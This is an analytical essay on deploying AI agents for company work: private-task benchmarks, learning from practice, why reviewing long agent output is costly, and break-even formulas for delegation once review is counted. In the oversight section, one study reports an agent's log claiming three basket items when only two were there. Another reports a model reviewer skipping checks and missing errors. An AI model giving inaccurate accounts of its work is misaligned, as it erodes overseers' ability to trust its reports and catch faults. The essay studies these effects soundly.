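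Missing context is the most important explanation for proprietary work, but it has the weakest support in these comparisons. In SWE-Bench Pro, the agent received the whole codebase, a description of the problem, a list of requirements and, where needed, the function names used in the tests. That is far more than most employees get with a bug report, so missing context probably explains little of the coding gap. A better experiment would give agents the same private tasks with and without a briefing from an experienced employee.

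Mercor, Scale AI and Surge AI, the companies behind these tests, all sell data for training or evaluating AI models, and a drop in scores on private tasks gives customers a reason to buy more. Buyers should therefore treat the size of the drop with caution, though they need not dismiss the scores. It is still safer to expect a model to do worse on a company's own work than on a public benchmark.

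### Following rules that are written down

Giving an agent the company's rules does not ensure that it will follow them. Surge AI's *Benchmarks* page describes HANDBOOK.md, a benchmark in which agents use internal company tools and must obey a handbook of about 100 pages. In November 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 52.3%, and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 47.1%. A handbook that long fits easily in a current model's context window, so lack of space is unlikely to be the main problem. The agent has to notice when a rule on page 70 applies to its current task, even if the request doesn't mention the rule.

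ERP-Bench tests a different kind of rule-following, in the planning software that manufacturers use to record orders, stock and production. Rana and Ivanov (2026), in *Anchor*, describe how they built its 300 tasks. An agent might have to fill several customers' orders by using existing stock, buying from suppliers or making the goods, while meeting every delivery date and spending as little as possible. Some rules are in the instructions, but others are in notes attached to particular customer, supplier or product records, which an agent will find only if it looks.

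Rana and Ivanov write each business process as a mathematical problem, with decisions to make, rules to obey and a quantity to minimise, such as cost. A solver finds the best possible plan. The same program then generates the instructions, the company's records and the checks, so a mismatch between the task and its grader is less likely than in SWE-Bench Pro. Any plan that obeys the rules and costs as little as the solver's gets full marks for cost, even if it uses different suppliers.

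Agents met all the hard constraints in 25.9% of 15,000 trials and found the best possible plan in 17.4%. When an agent met every constraint, its plan was usually close to the best one, averaging 93.4 out of 100. The agents were evidently good at saving money but often broke a constraint. A medium-difficulty task has about 73 checks, and an agent with an independent 98% chance of passing each one would pass them all only 23% of the time.

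The 25.9% is an average over ten combinations of model and interface, and the best systems did much better. Claude Opus 4.7 solved 60.7% of tasks at least once in five attempts when it could send commands directly to the software, 44.3% when it had to use a web browser, and 38.3% when it had to click on a picture of the screen. The average task cost about $5 with direct commands, $77 in the browser and $33 with the picture. The three set-ups also gave the agent different tools, so the type of access may not account for the whole difference. Still, a company that gives an agent access only through the screens made for employees may pay more and get worse results.

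These tasks are also clearer than many real requests. Rana and Ivanov acknowledge that their instructions are unusually explicit and that their method does not suit work that depends on negotiation or a manager's unstated judgment. A system that fails these tasks would probably do worse on vaguer versions of them.

### Learning on the job

A new employee also starts without knowing the suppliers, the unwritten rules or which policies people ignore. She learns by asking colleagues, watching how they work and having her mistakes corrected, and after a few months she needs much less help. The developers in METR's trial worked on their own projects and had years of this kind of knowledge.

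Most AI models don't learn from everyday use, because training sets their internal parameters and these normally stay unchanged afterward. If a manager corrects an agent on Monday, the correction will affect its work on Tuesday only if the software around the model has saved it and includes it in the model's input. Giving the agent the company's archives only partly helps. Doubao (2026), ByteDance's AI research group, points out that records of work usually omit the trial and error behind experts' results. An archive may contain the final contract but not the three drafts that a partner rejected, or the reasons for rejecting them.

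Epoch AI built EBR-bench to measure whether agents improve with practice. The agent repeatedly plays the opening part of *Earthborne Rangers*, an obscure board game that models are unlikely to have memorised. One playthrough has 21 objectives and takes an experienced person two to four hours. The agent can read the rules and keep notes between games. In the current version, it plays ten times, and its result is the better of its scores from the last two games.

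In the first results, reported in Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (July 2026), GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did not improve over 30 games. They tried few strategies and kept taking avoidable damage. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 lost 2.1 cards per round to "fatigue", the game's main hazard, compared with about 0.6 for an expert and 3.5 for random play.

This finding is already out of date. Epoch AI now also runs agents that get only two games, and subtracts their score from the score of agents that get ten. According to Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* page, by October Claude Opus 5.5 had gained five objectives from the extra practice in one setting, and other leading models had gained two or three. Ou's *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* describes Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 as the first models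 to improve substantially over ten games. The comparison with people is inexact because Epoch AI compares their first two games with their last two in the same run. Players who knew that their early games didn't count may have tried less hard in them, which would make their improvement look larger than it was.

Other evidence also suggests that models now learn quickly in unfamiliar settings. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model needed fewer actions than the human baseline on a test made of new puzzle games, counting only the levels it completed.

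A board game is much easier to learn from than a job. Its rules are written down and don't change, and a player can lose without harming anyone. An employee may wait months to find out that a supplier resents being chased for paperwork, and may never learn why a report went unread. An outside audit of EBR-bench in July also found that agents left contradictions in their notes and filled them with anecdotes instead of general strategies. More capable models have since taken better notes. In a company, an agent also has to know which of its notes to discard, because last year's policy can be in the same folder as this year's.

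### Can documents and memory supply the context?

Agents may not need to learn as people do if a company can give them the relevant knowledge. A harness can search internal documents and give the model the useful ones, which engineers call *retrieval*. It can also store corrections for later tasks, and staff can write standing instructions. An agent can read thousands of pages in less than a morning, much faster than a new employee, and once a lesson is saved, every copy of the agent can use it. Many private facts and rules are written down, so this could close a large part of the gap.

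In July, Epoch AI gave agents on EBR-bench a guide with all the advice that one experienced player could think of. The agents achieved between 2 and 3.5 more of the 21 objectives, depending on the model, but remained well below the expert. A later guide with step-by-step instructions helped more, so a company might get better results from a step-by-step procedure than from a list of principles.

Writing the knowledge down may also take less time than expected. Rana and Ivanov needed about 20 hours of interviews with ten specialists, and another 20 hours of their time for review, to describe 29 kinds of business process. AlphaEval took about a month per company for an average of 13 tasks. The two projects had different aims, but the difference in time is consistent with specialists finding it easier to list explicit rules about orders and stock than the judgments behind a hiring decision or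 an investment report.

Written instructions can also be incomplete. Instructions based on the clinical-data company's first description would have missed several steps that came up only in later meetings. A manager often discovers a missing rule only when an agent breaks it, so the instructions will improve mainly through corrections, and someone has to review the work closely enough to catch the mistakes. Even with corrected instructions, HANDBOOK.md suggests that an agent will miss some of the rules it is given.

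An agent also needs access, which documents can't provide. In the case of the delayed bank transfer, the agent could have perfect notes on how the bank handles fraud and still be unable to open the customer's file. The bank would have to decide which records the agent may read, what it may tell the customer, and who is responsible if it gets that wrong.

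## Why does review cost rise with task length?

Somebody has to find an agent's mistakes before anyone can correct them, and this review effort is also called *review cost*. People often say that review cost rises as agents take on longer tasks, which can mean three different things:

- Reviewers spend more time in total on a long piece of work than on a short one. The evidence for this is good in software, and it is hard to see why other work would differ.
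- Review takes up a larger share of the time a person would need to do the job. There are reasons to expect this when the parts of a job depend heavily on each other, but there are hardly any measurements.
- Reviewers catch a smaller fraction of the faults. Experiments and company records point this way, though less clearly than the people who quote them tend to suggest.

Review time and the fraction of faults caught depend on each other, because a reviewer can always save time by missing more. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, describes the trade-off with a formula from search theory. If it takes κ minutes on average to find a fault that is there, a reviewer who checks for V minutes will find it with probability

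1 − e^(−V/κ).

Suppose κ is 30 minutes for a short report. A reviewer who spends an hour has an 86% chance of finding the fault. In a report four times as long, κ might be 120 minutes, and the same hour would give only a 39% chance. The reviewer would need four hours to get back to 86%. Review time would then rise in proportion to the report's length, so its share of the work would stay the same. The share rises only if κ grows faster than the report's length.

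### How length makes checking harder

The simplest reason is that longer tasks give reviewers more to read. Agents are wordy even on small jobs. *Copilot or Culprit?* (2026) found that in open-source projects, the median bug report involving AI had 2,573 characters, compared with 1,636 for other reports. An agent also leaves a record of its actions, most of which may not matter. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a run of 98 actions over 22 minutes in which only two changed anything outside the agent's workspace. The agent renamed an account and sent a message to the wrong person, and a reviewer would have to find those two actions among the 98. Failed attempts lengthen the record further and can turn a task that needs twenty operations into one with eighty.

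Longer work also has more parts that can conflict. A project with n parts has n(n − 1)/2 pairs of parts, so quadrupling the parts from 10 to 40 multiplies the pairs by about 17, from 45 to 780. In a well-designed system, the parts in most pairs don't affect each other, so a reviewer doesn't have to check every pair, but someone has to know which pairs matter.

Some of what a reviewer must consider lies outside the work under review. Farrag (2026), in *Reviewing Beyond the Change*, examined 92,042 review comments on agents' pull requests and found that 6.5% named existing code that the agent had not touched. In one case, a reviewer said that another function already in the project was the more common choice. The odds of such a comment were about 35% higher in projects with ten times as many code files. Human pull requests showed a similar pattern, so the size of the surrounding system seems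 to matter whoever wrote the change.

A reviewer must also reconstruct someone else's reasoning. Farrag cites research at Microsoft from 2013, long before coding agents, which found that reviewers' main difficulty was understanding the change. An analyst who excludes three customers from an average knows why she did it, but her reviewer sees only the average and perhaps a footnote. Good explanations probably help. In *How AI Coding Agents Communicate* (2026), reviewers responded faster to agents' pull requests with better-structured descriptions, although the projects that got them may have differed in other ways.

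But an agent's account of its own work can be wrong. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, watched people use an agent to order a pizza online. One participant added garlic puffs and fries. The agent's log listed three items in the basket, and the participant believed it, but the basket held only two.

When nobody knows the right answer, checking a claim means redoing part of the work behind it. *Copilot or Culprit?* describes a security company that used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to write a detailed report of several weaknesses in the program Browser-use. One supposed attack relied on changing a web address that the program reads. The address was fixed in the code, where an attacker could not change it, but even a careful reading of the report would not have shown this, so the project's responder had to trace where the address came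 from.

Early mistakes add to review work because a reviewer who finds one has to recheck whatever depends on it. Suppose every step of a task builds on the steps before it. A task twice as long will have about twice as many mistakes, and each will have, on average, twice as much later work depending on it. If the reviewer finds the mistakes one at a time and rechecks all the dependent work after fixing each one, rechecking grows about fourfold. Few tasks are so tightly connected, but this effect and the growing number of pairs are the best reasons to think review could take up a rising share of the work.

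Finally, the results of long projects often take months to appear. A reviewer can check the arithmetic in a new pricing plan today, but can only predict whether customers will leave because of it. An *escaped error* is a fault that review misses and that does damage once the work is in use. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that human time and slow feedback limit how far the cost of checking can fall, while cheaper computing keeps reducing the cost of doing the work. They note that the first popular uses of AI were chat, images and short pieces of code, which a person can check in seconds. Their paper is economic theory, so it explains why the cost of review might rise but doesn't measure whether it has.

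### Code review before agents

The most quoted measurements come from Cisco, where 50 developers spent ten months reviewing every change to a conferencing program. AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever* summarises 2,500 of these reviews, which ended in May 2006. Reviewers found far fewer faults per line when a change was longer than 200 lines. The article recommends reviewing no more than 400 lines at once, at no more than about 500 lines an hour, and stopping after 60 to 90 minutes. Smart Bear, which analysed the data, sells the review software that Cisco used and still advertises a guide stating that reviewers find almost no faults per line above 400 lines.

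Reviewers who find fewer faults per line in large changes aren't necessarily missing more of them. Nobody knew how many faults each change contained, and large changes often include repetitive code with little in it to get wrong. Dividing by the number of lines also exaggerates the pattern, since one fault in a 20-line change is a rate of 50 per thousand lines, while one fault in a 500-line change is a rate of two.

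Other results from the same study make the pattern harder to interpret. According to a critical blog post, *Smart Bear, Cisco, and the Largest Study on Code Review Ever*, reviewers' reading speed had no clear relationship with the size of the change, and the number of faults they found per hour was roughly steady. If both were exactly true, the number of faults found per line would be steady too, so a few small reviews with very high rates may account for much of the decline. In a sample of 300 reviews, 61% found no faults.

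The steady reading speed means that reviewers spend twice as long on twice the code. This supports the claim that total review time rises with size, but is mild evidence against the claim that its share also rises. Reviewers may have needed to slow down on large changes and failed to do so, in which case they would have missed more faults instead of spending more hours.

A later experiment avoided the main weakness of the Cisco study, because the researchers planted the faults themselves. Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022), in *First Come First Served*, asked 106 developers to review a change of five files, each about 50 lines long. The first and last files each contained one of two unrelated faults, and half the developers saw the faults in the opposite order. Developers had 64% lower odds of finding one fault, a boundary case that the code failed to handle, when it was in the last file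 rather than the first. Position made no difference to whether they found the other, a missing command that let the program run on into the wrong instructions. So attention can fade within a fairly small review, but some faults are noticeable enough to be found anyway.

*Does Order Matter?* (Rahman, Codabux and Roy, 2026) looked for the same effect in 330,343 pull requests. Each additional file in a change reduced the odds that any given file received a comment by about 8.7%. If that rate is the same for every added file, a file in a twelve-file change has about 60% lower odds of getting a comment than a file in a two-file change.

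Fewer comments did not always mean more escaped errors. Rahman and colleagues counted how often files later needed a bug fix and found that the rate was lowest in changes of around ten files and higher in both very small and very large ones. They suggest that a tiny change may not give the reviewer enough context. Files that had received comments were also no less likely to need a fix, perhaps because reviewers comment most on difficult code. The data are therefore a poor measure of how many faults reviewers miss, but they weaken the common advice that a smaller change is always safer.

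### Pull requests written by agents

Agents can make code changes larger. In *We 3.5x'd Our Pull Requests with AI*, the software company Lunar Logic compared two of its own similar projects. Developers wrote the code for the earlier one with some help from autocomplete, and Claude wrote all the code for the later one. The average pull request grew from 232 changed lines to 817, and the median from 66 to 210. The share of very small changes, which are the easiest to review, fell from one in five to one in twenty. The company says in the post's subtitle that it now catches fewer bugs, but it inferred this from the Cisco study and didn't measure it.

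Larger changes also take more effort to review. *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) measures effort by the number of reviews and comments, which is more closely related to a change's size than waiting time is. In *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (2026), maintainers were less likely to merge larger changes, even after the analysis accounted for which agent wrote them and how engaged the reviewers were. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) finds that unmerged changes were larger and touched more files, though they drew only about 5% more review comments.

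Reviewers also seem to go back and forth slightly more over AI-written code of any size. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people took 11.8% more rounds to review AI-generated code than human code. Each round also takes the author's time. Bhati cites a Google estimate that authors spend about 60 minutes actively getting a typical change through review. When the author is an agent, some of that work falls to the person who assigned the task.

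Waiting times for pull requests appear to contradict this. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) uses data from LogicStar, which develops AI for maintaining software, and finds that projects merged agents' pull requests faster than human ones in every month covered. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) also finds slightly shorter waits for agents' changes and slightly more comments on them, but both differences are negligible overall. The paper suggests that some agents get narrower, better-defined tasks.

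A pull request can also merge quickly because nobody reviewed it. Amplifying's *Coding Agents* page covers 230 agent pull requests that established projects merged in May and June 2026, and 44.3% had no human reviewer. Among those from OpenAI's Codex, 39% had a human reviewer and the median time to merge was 11 minutes. Among those from Cursor, 88% had one and the median was 4.3 hours. These numbers are rough because there were so few pull requests per agent, but they show why a quick merge is weak evidence that a change was easy to review.

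Maintainers apparently save their attention for the changes most likely to cause trouble. In the LogicStar data, projects that merged some changes without review did so for 69% of agents' changes to tests and 25% of their bug fixes. For human changes, the share was between 8% and 14% for every type of change.

When someone reviews an agent's work, the reviewer is often the person who requested it. Help Net Security's *Small teams are the heaviest users of AI coding agents* (2026) reports that for 78.9% of the agents' changes in pull requests from May to July 2025, a single developer did the reviewing, correcting and merging. Other programs do much of the remaining review. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026), only 8% of the reviewed agent pull requests had exclusively human reviewers, compared with 25% of human-written ones. These counts would miss any maintainers who read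 a change without leaving a comment.

Even for code written by people, researchers disagree about whether the size of a change affects how long it waits. *Do Small Code Changes Merge Faster?* (2022) cites a study of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, in which larger changes took longer to review but not longer to enter the official code. A change spends most of its waiting time in a queue, and the reviewer does no work on it during that time.

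Bhati describes a study of more than 100,000 developers in which autonomous coding agents increased commits, or saved code changes, by 180% but software releases by only 30%. Review may be holding up releases, but testing, planning and a lack of demand for more of them could also account for part of the difference.

### Timing experts on longer documents

The best timing data outside software comes from *GDPval* (2025), OpenAI's test of professional work. Patwardhan and colleagues report that 220 of the tasks would each take an expert 404 minutes on average, and that graders took an average of 109 minutes to assess an AI's version, or 27% as long. That is a long time to review documents that often run to only a few pages or slides.

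The 27% ratio of review time to task time may not apply to an ordinary office. Experts estimated the 404 minutes of task time themselves, while software recorded the 109 minutes of review. The graders were also comparing the AI's version with a human professional's. This gave them more to read but also a good answer to check against, which a manager who delegates a task to an agent doesn't have. Nobody measured how many faults the graders missed.

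Patwardhan and colleagues published only the average review time, so their results can't show whether review takes a larger share of task time on longer tasks. But they found that AI versions beat human ones most often on tasks under two hours and steadily less often on longer ones. The AI's work on longer tasks would therefore need more correction, even if reading it took the same share of the time.

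*AI-Assisted Scientific Assessment* (2026) describes a climate-science project that is closer to long work. Thirteen scientists used an AI assistant to produce a report, which went through 104 versions. They logged about 46.5 hours in the tool, or roughly 3.5 hours each. The number of references rose from 26 in an AI-generated draft to 67 in the final report, so the scientists were adding material as well as checking it. The log doesn't separate the two activities or include any proofreading they did elsewhere.

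Researchers could test whether the share rises by planting known faults in AI-written documents of 5, 20 and 80 pages and having experts review them. They would need to record both review time and missed faults, since a reviewer could keep the share constant by reading longer documents less carefully.

### Attention and trust

An expert with plenty of time may still miss faults, especially rare ones. In 2005, the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found that people searching images for a target missed about 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but about 30% when only one in a hundred did. The effect matters for luggage screeners, who look at thousands of harmless bags, and it could also affect people who review agents. As an agent improves, its reviewer goes longer between faults and may become worse at noticing them. Long outputs make this worse because concentration declines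 after 60 to 90 minutes, according to the Cisco study, and a thorough check can easily take longer than that.

People may also look less carefully because they trust the system, which psychologists call *automation bias*. Lijo describes a trial in which management consultants worked on a problem that researchers had chosen because GPT-4 handled it badly. Without AI, 84.5% of the consultants got the right answer, in an average of 37.7 minutes. With GPT-4 and a short introduction to using it, only 60.0% did, in 26.2 minutes. The consultants may have trusted the model too much, or they may have decided that checking its answer wasn't worth the trouble in an experiment. We can't tell which from the published data.

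Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found similar problems with agents that use a web browser. They asked people to work out, with an agent's help, how much a family of four would save by buying annual aquarium passes. Ten of the twelve completed attempts were wrong. The agent's record of its steps was long and repetitive, and participants overlooked small mistakes that changed the answer.

The researchers then designed a display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. In a test with twelve people, it helped them find errors faster but did not make their final judgments meaningfully more accurate. When they missed an error, they were more confident in the wrong answer than people who used the original display. Participants in the studies often accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process seemed reasonable. These studies were small and used short tasks, but a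 longer task gives an agent more reasonable-looking steps to display.

AI reviewers can also check too little when they expect few errors. Lijo had Claude Sonnet 5.5 check short financial briefs, each with nine figures, against company filings. The model could look up the source of any figure, and each lookup took a stated amount of time. In one test, 30% of the briefs contained a wrong figure. When Lijo told the model the true rate, it caught every error. When he told it the rate was 3%, it made about seven fewer lookups per brief and missed an error in 22.5% of the briefs.

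The model could find these errors, since it corrected the wrong figure every time it looked up a line that exposed the mistake. When Lijo told it to treat the 3% as unverified, most reviews still checked nothing. This shows how a good reputation can lead to escaped errors without any loss of skill, although one model following instructions about costs is not evidence about how people behave.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that most of what researchers know about human oversight comes from studies of simpler systems. People in those studies typically accepted or rejected one suggestion at a time. Researchers have rarely tested whether the findings apply to someone who returns after several hours to find that an agent has edited dozens of files, run commands and changed its plan. Reviewing all of that is unlikely to be easier than judging a single suggestion.

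### Seventeen million lines that nobody had to read

The strongest counterexample to the idea that longer work takes more effort to review is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, released the 17-million-line proof on 20 November 2026. One person reading 400 lines an hour would need more than twenty years of full-time work to read it, but mathematicians confirmed within a day that it was correct.

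They could do this because the proof is in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every logical step. Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains what they had to establish:

1. The formal statement of the hypothesis is right. It was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and experts had examined it carefully.
2. The code compiles. Dozens of people ran it and got the same result.
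3. The code proves that statement and not a subtly different one. Two independent tools compared them.
4. Each step of the proof is valid. Several checking programs, written by different people in different programming languages, all accepted it.

Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, records in a log of his own checks, *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), that all 175,187 files of the proof compiled without errors and that one independent checker accepted the whole proof in under 28 minutes. People needed to judge only the statement, which is short, and whether to trust the checkers, which mathematicians can reuse for the next proof.

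Length barely mattered here because Lean removes most of the difficulties that a human reviewer faces. Its check isn't affected by fatigue, Claude's reputation, or Claude's reasons for choosing an approach, and any invalid step makes it fail immediately. A proof ten times as long would have needed more computing time but hardly any more human attention.

Checking that a proof is correct is much easier than understanding it. Maier (2026) notes in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge released the code with a four-page note and no paper. Mathematicians who want to know why the hypothesis is true still have a lot to work through. A company has the same problem if its staff must maintain or explain what an agent produced. A guarantee that software works today may not be enough if people will need to change it later.

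The Riemann hypothesis also has an exact statement that mathematicians agreed on long before any proof. The finance director who wants fewer stuck invoices has no such statement, so someone would first have to define an acceptable process. A proof would then rely on that definition, and on any assumptions about the world, without checking them. Krentsel and colleagues give the example of a proof that a storage system will survive a crash, which may assume that the disk saves data in a way the real disk doesn't.

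Review cost therefore depends on how easily someone can check the work as well as on its length. InfoQ (2026) reports that engineers at the software company Rootly consider the damage a mistake could do a more useful signal than the size of a change. Potential damage affects how much checking is worthwhile, while ease of checking affects how much work it takes to reach a given level of confidence. For example, if an agent reconciled ten thousand payments overnight, a clerk could catch most errors by comparing the totals with the bank's and investigating the differences. A manager, however, could take several days to check a one-page recommendation about which supplier to drop.

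## When does delegation save time once review is counted?

A clerk who can check ten thousand payments against the bank's totals probably saves a lot of time by giving the job to an agent. A manager who needs several days to check a one-page recommendation might do better to write it alone. To work out which kind of case a task is, a company has to estimate five quantities:

- H, the hours a person would need to do the task without an agent
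- B, the hours people spend briefing the agent and reviewing its output, whether or not it succeeds
- p, the chance that the output is acceptable
- d, the chance that the reviewer notices when it isn't
- L, the damage from an escaped error, converted into hours

When the reviewer catches a failure, a person does the task again from the start, which costs H. When the reviewer misses one, the company pays L. The expected cost of delegating is therefore

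B + (1 − p)[dH + (1 − d)L]

and delegation saves time when this is less than H.

If review is perfect, d is 1 and the condition simplifies to B < pH. People spend B on briefing and review every time, but they avoid doing the task themselves only when the agent succeeds. If briefing and review take 30% as long as the task, the agent has to succeed more than 30% of the time for delegation to save time.

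### A worked example

The table assumes an agent with a 16-hour time horizon whose success rate follows Ord's constant-hazard curve, so p = 2^(−H/16), and sets B at 0.3H. It shows the expected time delegation takes, first with perfect review and then with reviewers who miss a fifth of failures (d = 0.8). Each missed failure does damage counted as five times the length of the task (L = 5H).

| Task length | Agent's success rate | Cost with perfect review | Cost if a fifth of failures escape |
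|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 96% | 0.34H | 0.38H |
| 8 hours | 71% | 0.59H | 0.83H |
| 32 hours | 25% | 1.05H | 1.65H |

With perfect review, delegation stops saving time once a task would take a person about 28 hours, which is well beyond the agent's horizon. The agent will probably fail a task that long, but a 30% chance of avoiding 28 hours of work is worth about 8 hours of briefing and review. With imperfect review, the break-even point falls to about 11 hours, and the agent must succeed at least 61% of the time.

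Delegating short tasks saves the largest share of a person's time, but delegating a longer task can save more hours. With perfect review, the saving peaks at about 3.5 hours per task, for tasks of around 12 hours.

### What moves the break-even point

Both break-even points are proportional to the agent's horizon, which may be much shorter on a company's own work than on METR's tasks. If the horizon were one hour instead of 16, the break-even points would fall to about 1 hour 45 minutes and 43 minutes. Kinniment and colleagues also say the capabilities behind horizon estimates are getting harder to measure.

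The break-even point also depends on how the success rate changes with task length. Hamilton found a falling hazard rate (k = 0.6), which raises the success rate on tasks longer than the horizon. With that hazard rate, the break-even point rises from 28 hours to about 40 if review is perfect, but falls from 11 hours to 9 if review misses a fifth of failures.

Review may also take up a larger share of longer tasks. Suppose B is still 30% of an eight-hour task but grows with H^1.5, so a task four times as long needs eight times as much briefing and review. B is then 11% of a one-hour task and 60% of a 32-hour one. The break-even point with perfect review drops from 28 hours to 18. With imperfect review it drops by less than an hour, to about 10.5, because failed attempts already account for two thirds of the cost at that length. If errors are expensive and reviewers miss some of them, the agent's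 success rate matters more to a company than how review time grows.

The damage from a failed task often has little to do with how long the task takes. A one-hour change to a payment system might cause 100 hours of damage if it goes wrong. Even with a 96% success rate and a reviewer who catches four failures in five, delegating that change would take about 1.2 hours on average, including the expected damage, compared with one hour by hand.

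The formula probably overstates the time lost to failures that reviewers catch, because a person can often repair a draft instead of starting again. In 2025, METR roughly estimated that for larger software tasks, repairing an attempt that passed its tests would take about a third of the original time. If that held for every failure and review were perfect, delegating would never take more than 0.63H, so it would save time on tasks of any length. But some failures are much worse, and badly structured work can take longer to repair than to replace.

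People also make mistakes when they work without AI, so L should count only the additional errors that delegation lets through. Lijo's simpler test accounts for this by dividing the time saved per task by the increase in the share of finished work that contains an error. The result is the most time an error can waste before the tool stops being worthwhile. For example, a tool that saves 18 minutes per task and lets through three more errors per hundred tasks is worthwhile if an error wastes less than 600 minutes.

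In the trial where consultants used GPT-4 on a problem it handled badly, those given the model and a short introduction to it finished 11.5 minutes faster than those without it, but their error rate was 24.5 percentage points higher. Using the model was therefore worthwhile only if someone could correct a wrong answer in less than about 47 minutes, and few clients could undo a bad business decision that quickly.

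### OpenAI's timed reviews

*GDPval* includes a version of this calculation with recorded review times. An expert asks a model for a draft, reviews it, and does the whole task personally if the draft isn't good enough. If the model takes M minutes, review takes R, and a share w of the drafts are good enough, the expected time is

M + R + (1 − w)H.

This is the break-even formula with perfect review and no briefing time. On average, an expert takes 404 minutes to do the task alone (H) and 109 minutes to review a draft (R). GPT-5 needed about 4.5 minutes per draft, and graders preferred its version to a professional's 39% of the time. The expected total with the model is 360 minutes, which makes the expert 1.12 times as fast as without it.

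| Model | Drafts that beat a professional's | Speed-up without review | Speed-up with one try | Speed-up with repeated tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327× | 0.87× | 0.46× |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186× | 1.02× | 1.06× |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161× | 1.08× | 1.28× |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90× | 1.12× | 1.39× |

These 2025 results show that a model's speed can be a misleading guide to the time it saves. GPT-4o produced drafts 327 times as fast as an expert, yet using it would have slowed the expert down. OpenAI's announcement of the test, which Lijo quotes, described frontier models as "roughly 100x faster and 100x cheaper" than experts, but that comparison leaves out review.

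The last column assumes that the expert keeps asking for drafts until one is good enough, and that each draft is equally likely to succeed. This is optimistic if a model tends to fail the same tasks repeatedly, as GPT-5 did in METR's tests. It is also pessimistic, because an expert would improve the instructions after a bad draft and review the next one faster.

OpenAI also counted a draft as a failure if it merely equalled the professional's or was usable but slightly worse. When other experts rated GPT-5's losing drafts, they most often called them acceptable but subpar, and about 29% of their ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic". If the expert had to redo only 29% of the unsuccessful drafts, the speed-up would be about 2.2 instead of 1.12.

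Newer models should do better. In the 2026 conference poster for *GDPval*, the top model matched or beat professionals in roughly 74% of comparisons. If its drafts took as long to produce and review as GPT-5's, one try would make the expert about 1.85 times as fast. But if the expert spends 109 minutes on every review, even a perfect model that answered instantly would make them only 3.7 times as fast. Lijo puts GPT-5's speed-up between 1.12 and 3.56, depending on how many drafts are acceptable and how much work the others need.

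The calculation leaves out two things that could take a lot of time. One is writing the instructions, because each task came with complete instructions already written. When OpenAI cut the instructions to 42% of their length on average, GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out the missing context. A manager who saves time by writing shorter instructions may therefore lose it again through more failures.

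Serious errors that reviewers miss can also do damage. Experts rated about 3% of GPT-5's losing drafts catastrophic, for example because they gave a wrong diagnosis or recommended fraud. If reviewers missed one in five of these, about one task in 270 would end with an undetected catastrophic error. The one-try method saves 44 minutes per task on average, so damage equivalent to about 200 hours of work per undetected catastrophic error would cancel the whole saving.

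### METR's developer trials

OpenAI calculated its speed-ups from separate timings of experts, models and graders, whereas METR timed people doing their own work with and without AI. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports METR's randomised trial, in which 16 developers completed 246 tasks on mature software projects they had known for an average of five years. METR randomly decided for each task whether the developer could use AI. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

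The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards believed the reduction had been 20%. They actually took 19% longer when they could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. A company that asked these developers whether the tools helped would have been told, wrongly, that they saved time.

Lijo reanalysed METR's published data. The 19% slowdown is the average proportional change across tasks. Measured in total hours, which gives long tasks more weight, the slowdown was 24%. With a method better suited to a sample of 16 developers, the interval around the 19% just includes zero, so a slowdown is likely but not certain. Each task was done only once, either with or without AI, so the share of tasks on which AI helped could be anywhere from 3% to 82%.

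The result fits the break-even formula. Developers who know their code well can do a task quickly themselves, so H is small and any time they spend on instructions and checking is a large share of it. They also hold the work to standards that an early-2025 model often couldn't meet. But the result doesn't test the formula directly, because the developers could use AI for as much or as little of a task as they liked, and few would have handed over whole tasks, as a company now might with an agent.

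METR began a second trial in August 2025, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that the returning developers took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference in either group.

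METR (2026) considers these figures unreliable, mainly because developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they held back tasks they didn't want to do by hand. One developer avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours without it. The trial therefore probably missed many of the tasks where AI helped most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have discouraged more people from taking part.

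Developers who used agents struggled to say how long a task had taken them, because they often worked on something else while the agent ran. METR thinks AI was speeding developers up by early 2026, but considers its data only very weak evidence of how much.

METR's later studies avoid some of these problems but introduce others. In February, METR (2026) had a language model read 5,305 records of Claude Code sessions by seven of its technical staff and estimate how long each task would have taken without AI. By those estimates, the staff finished their tasks about 1.5 to 13 times as fast with AI, but these figures are shaky because they rely on a model's guesses. Epoch AI also points out that people use AI to write code they would never have written by hand. If an agent takes one hour to build a dashboard that would have taken a person ten, it hasn't saved nine hours unless someone would have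 built the dashboard anyway.

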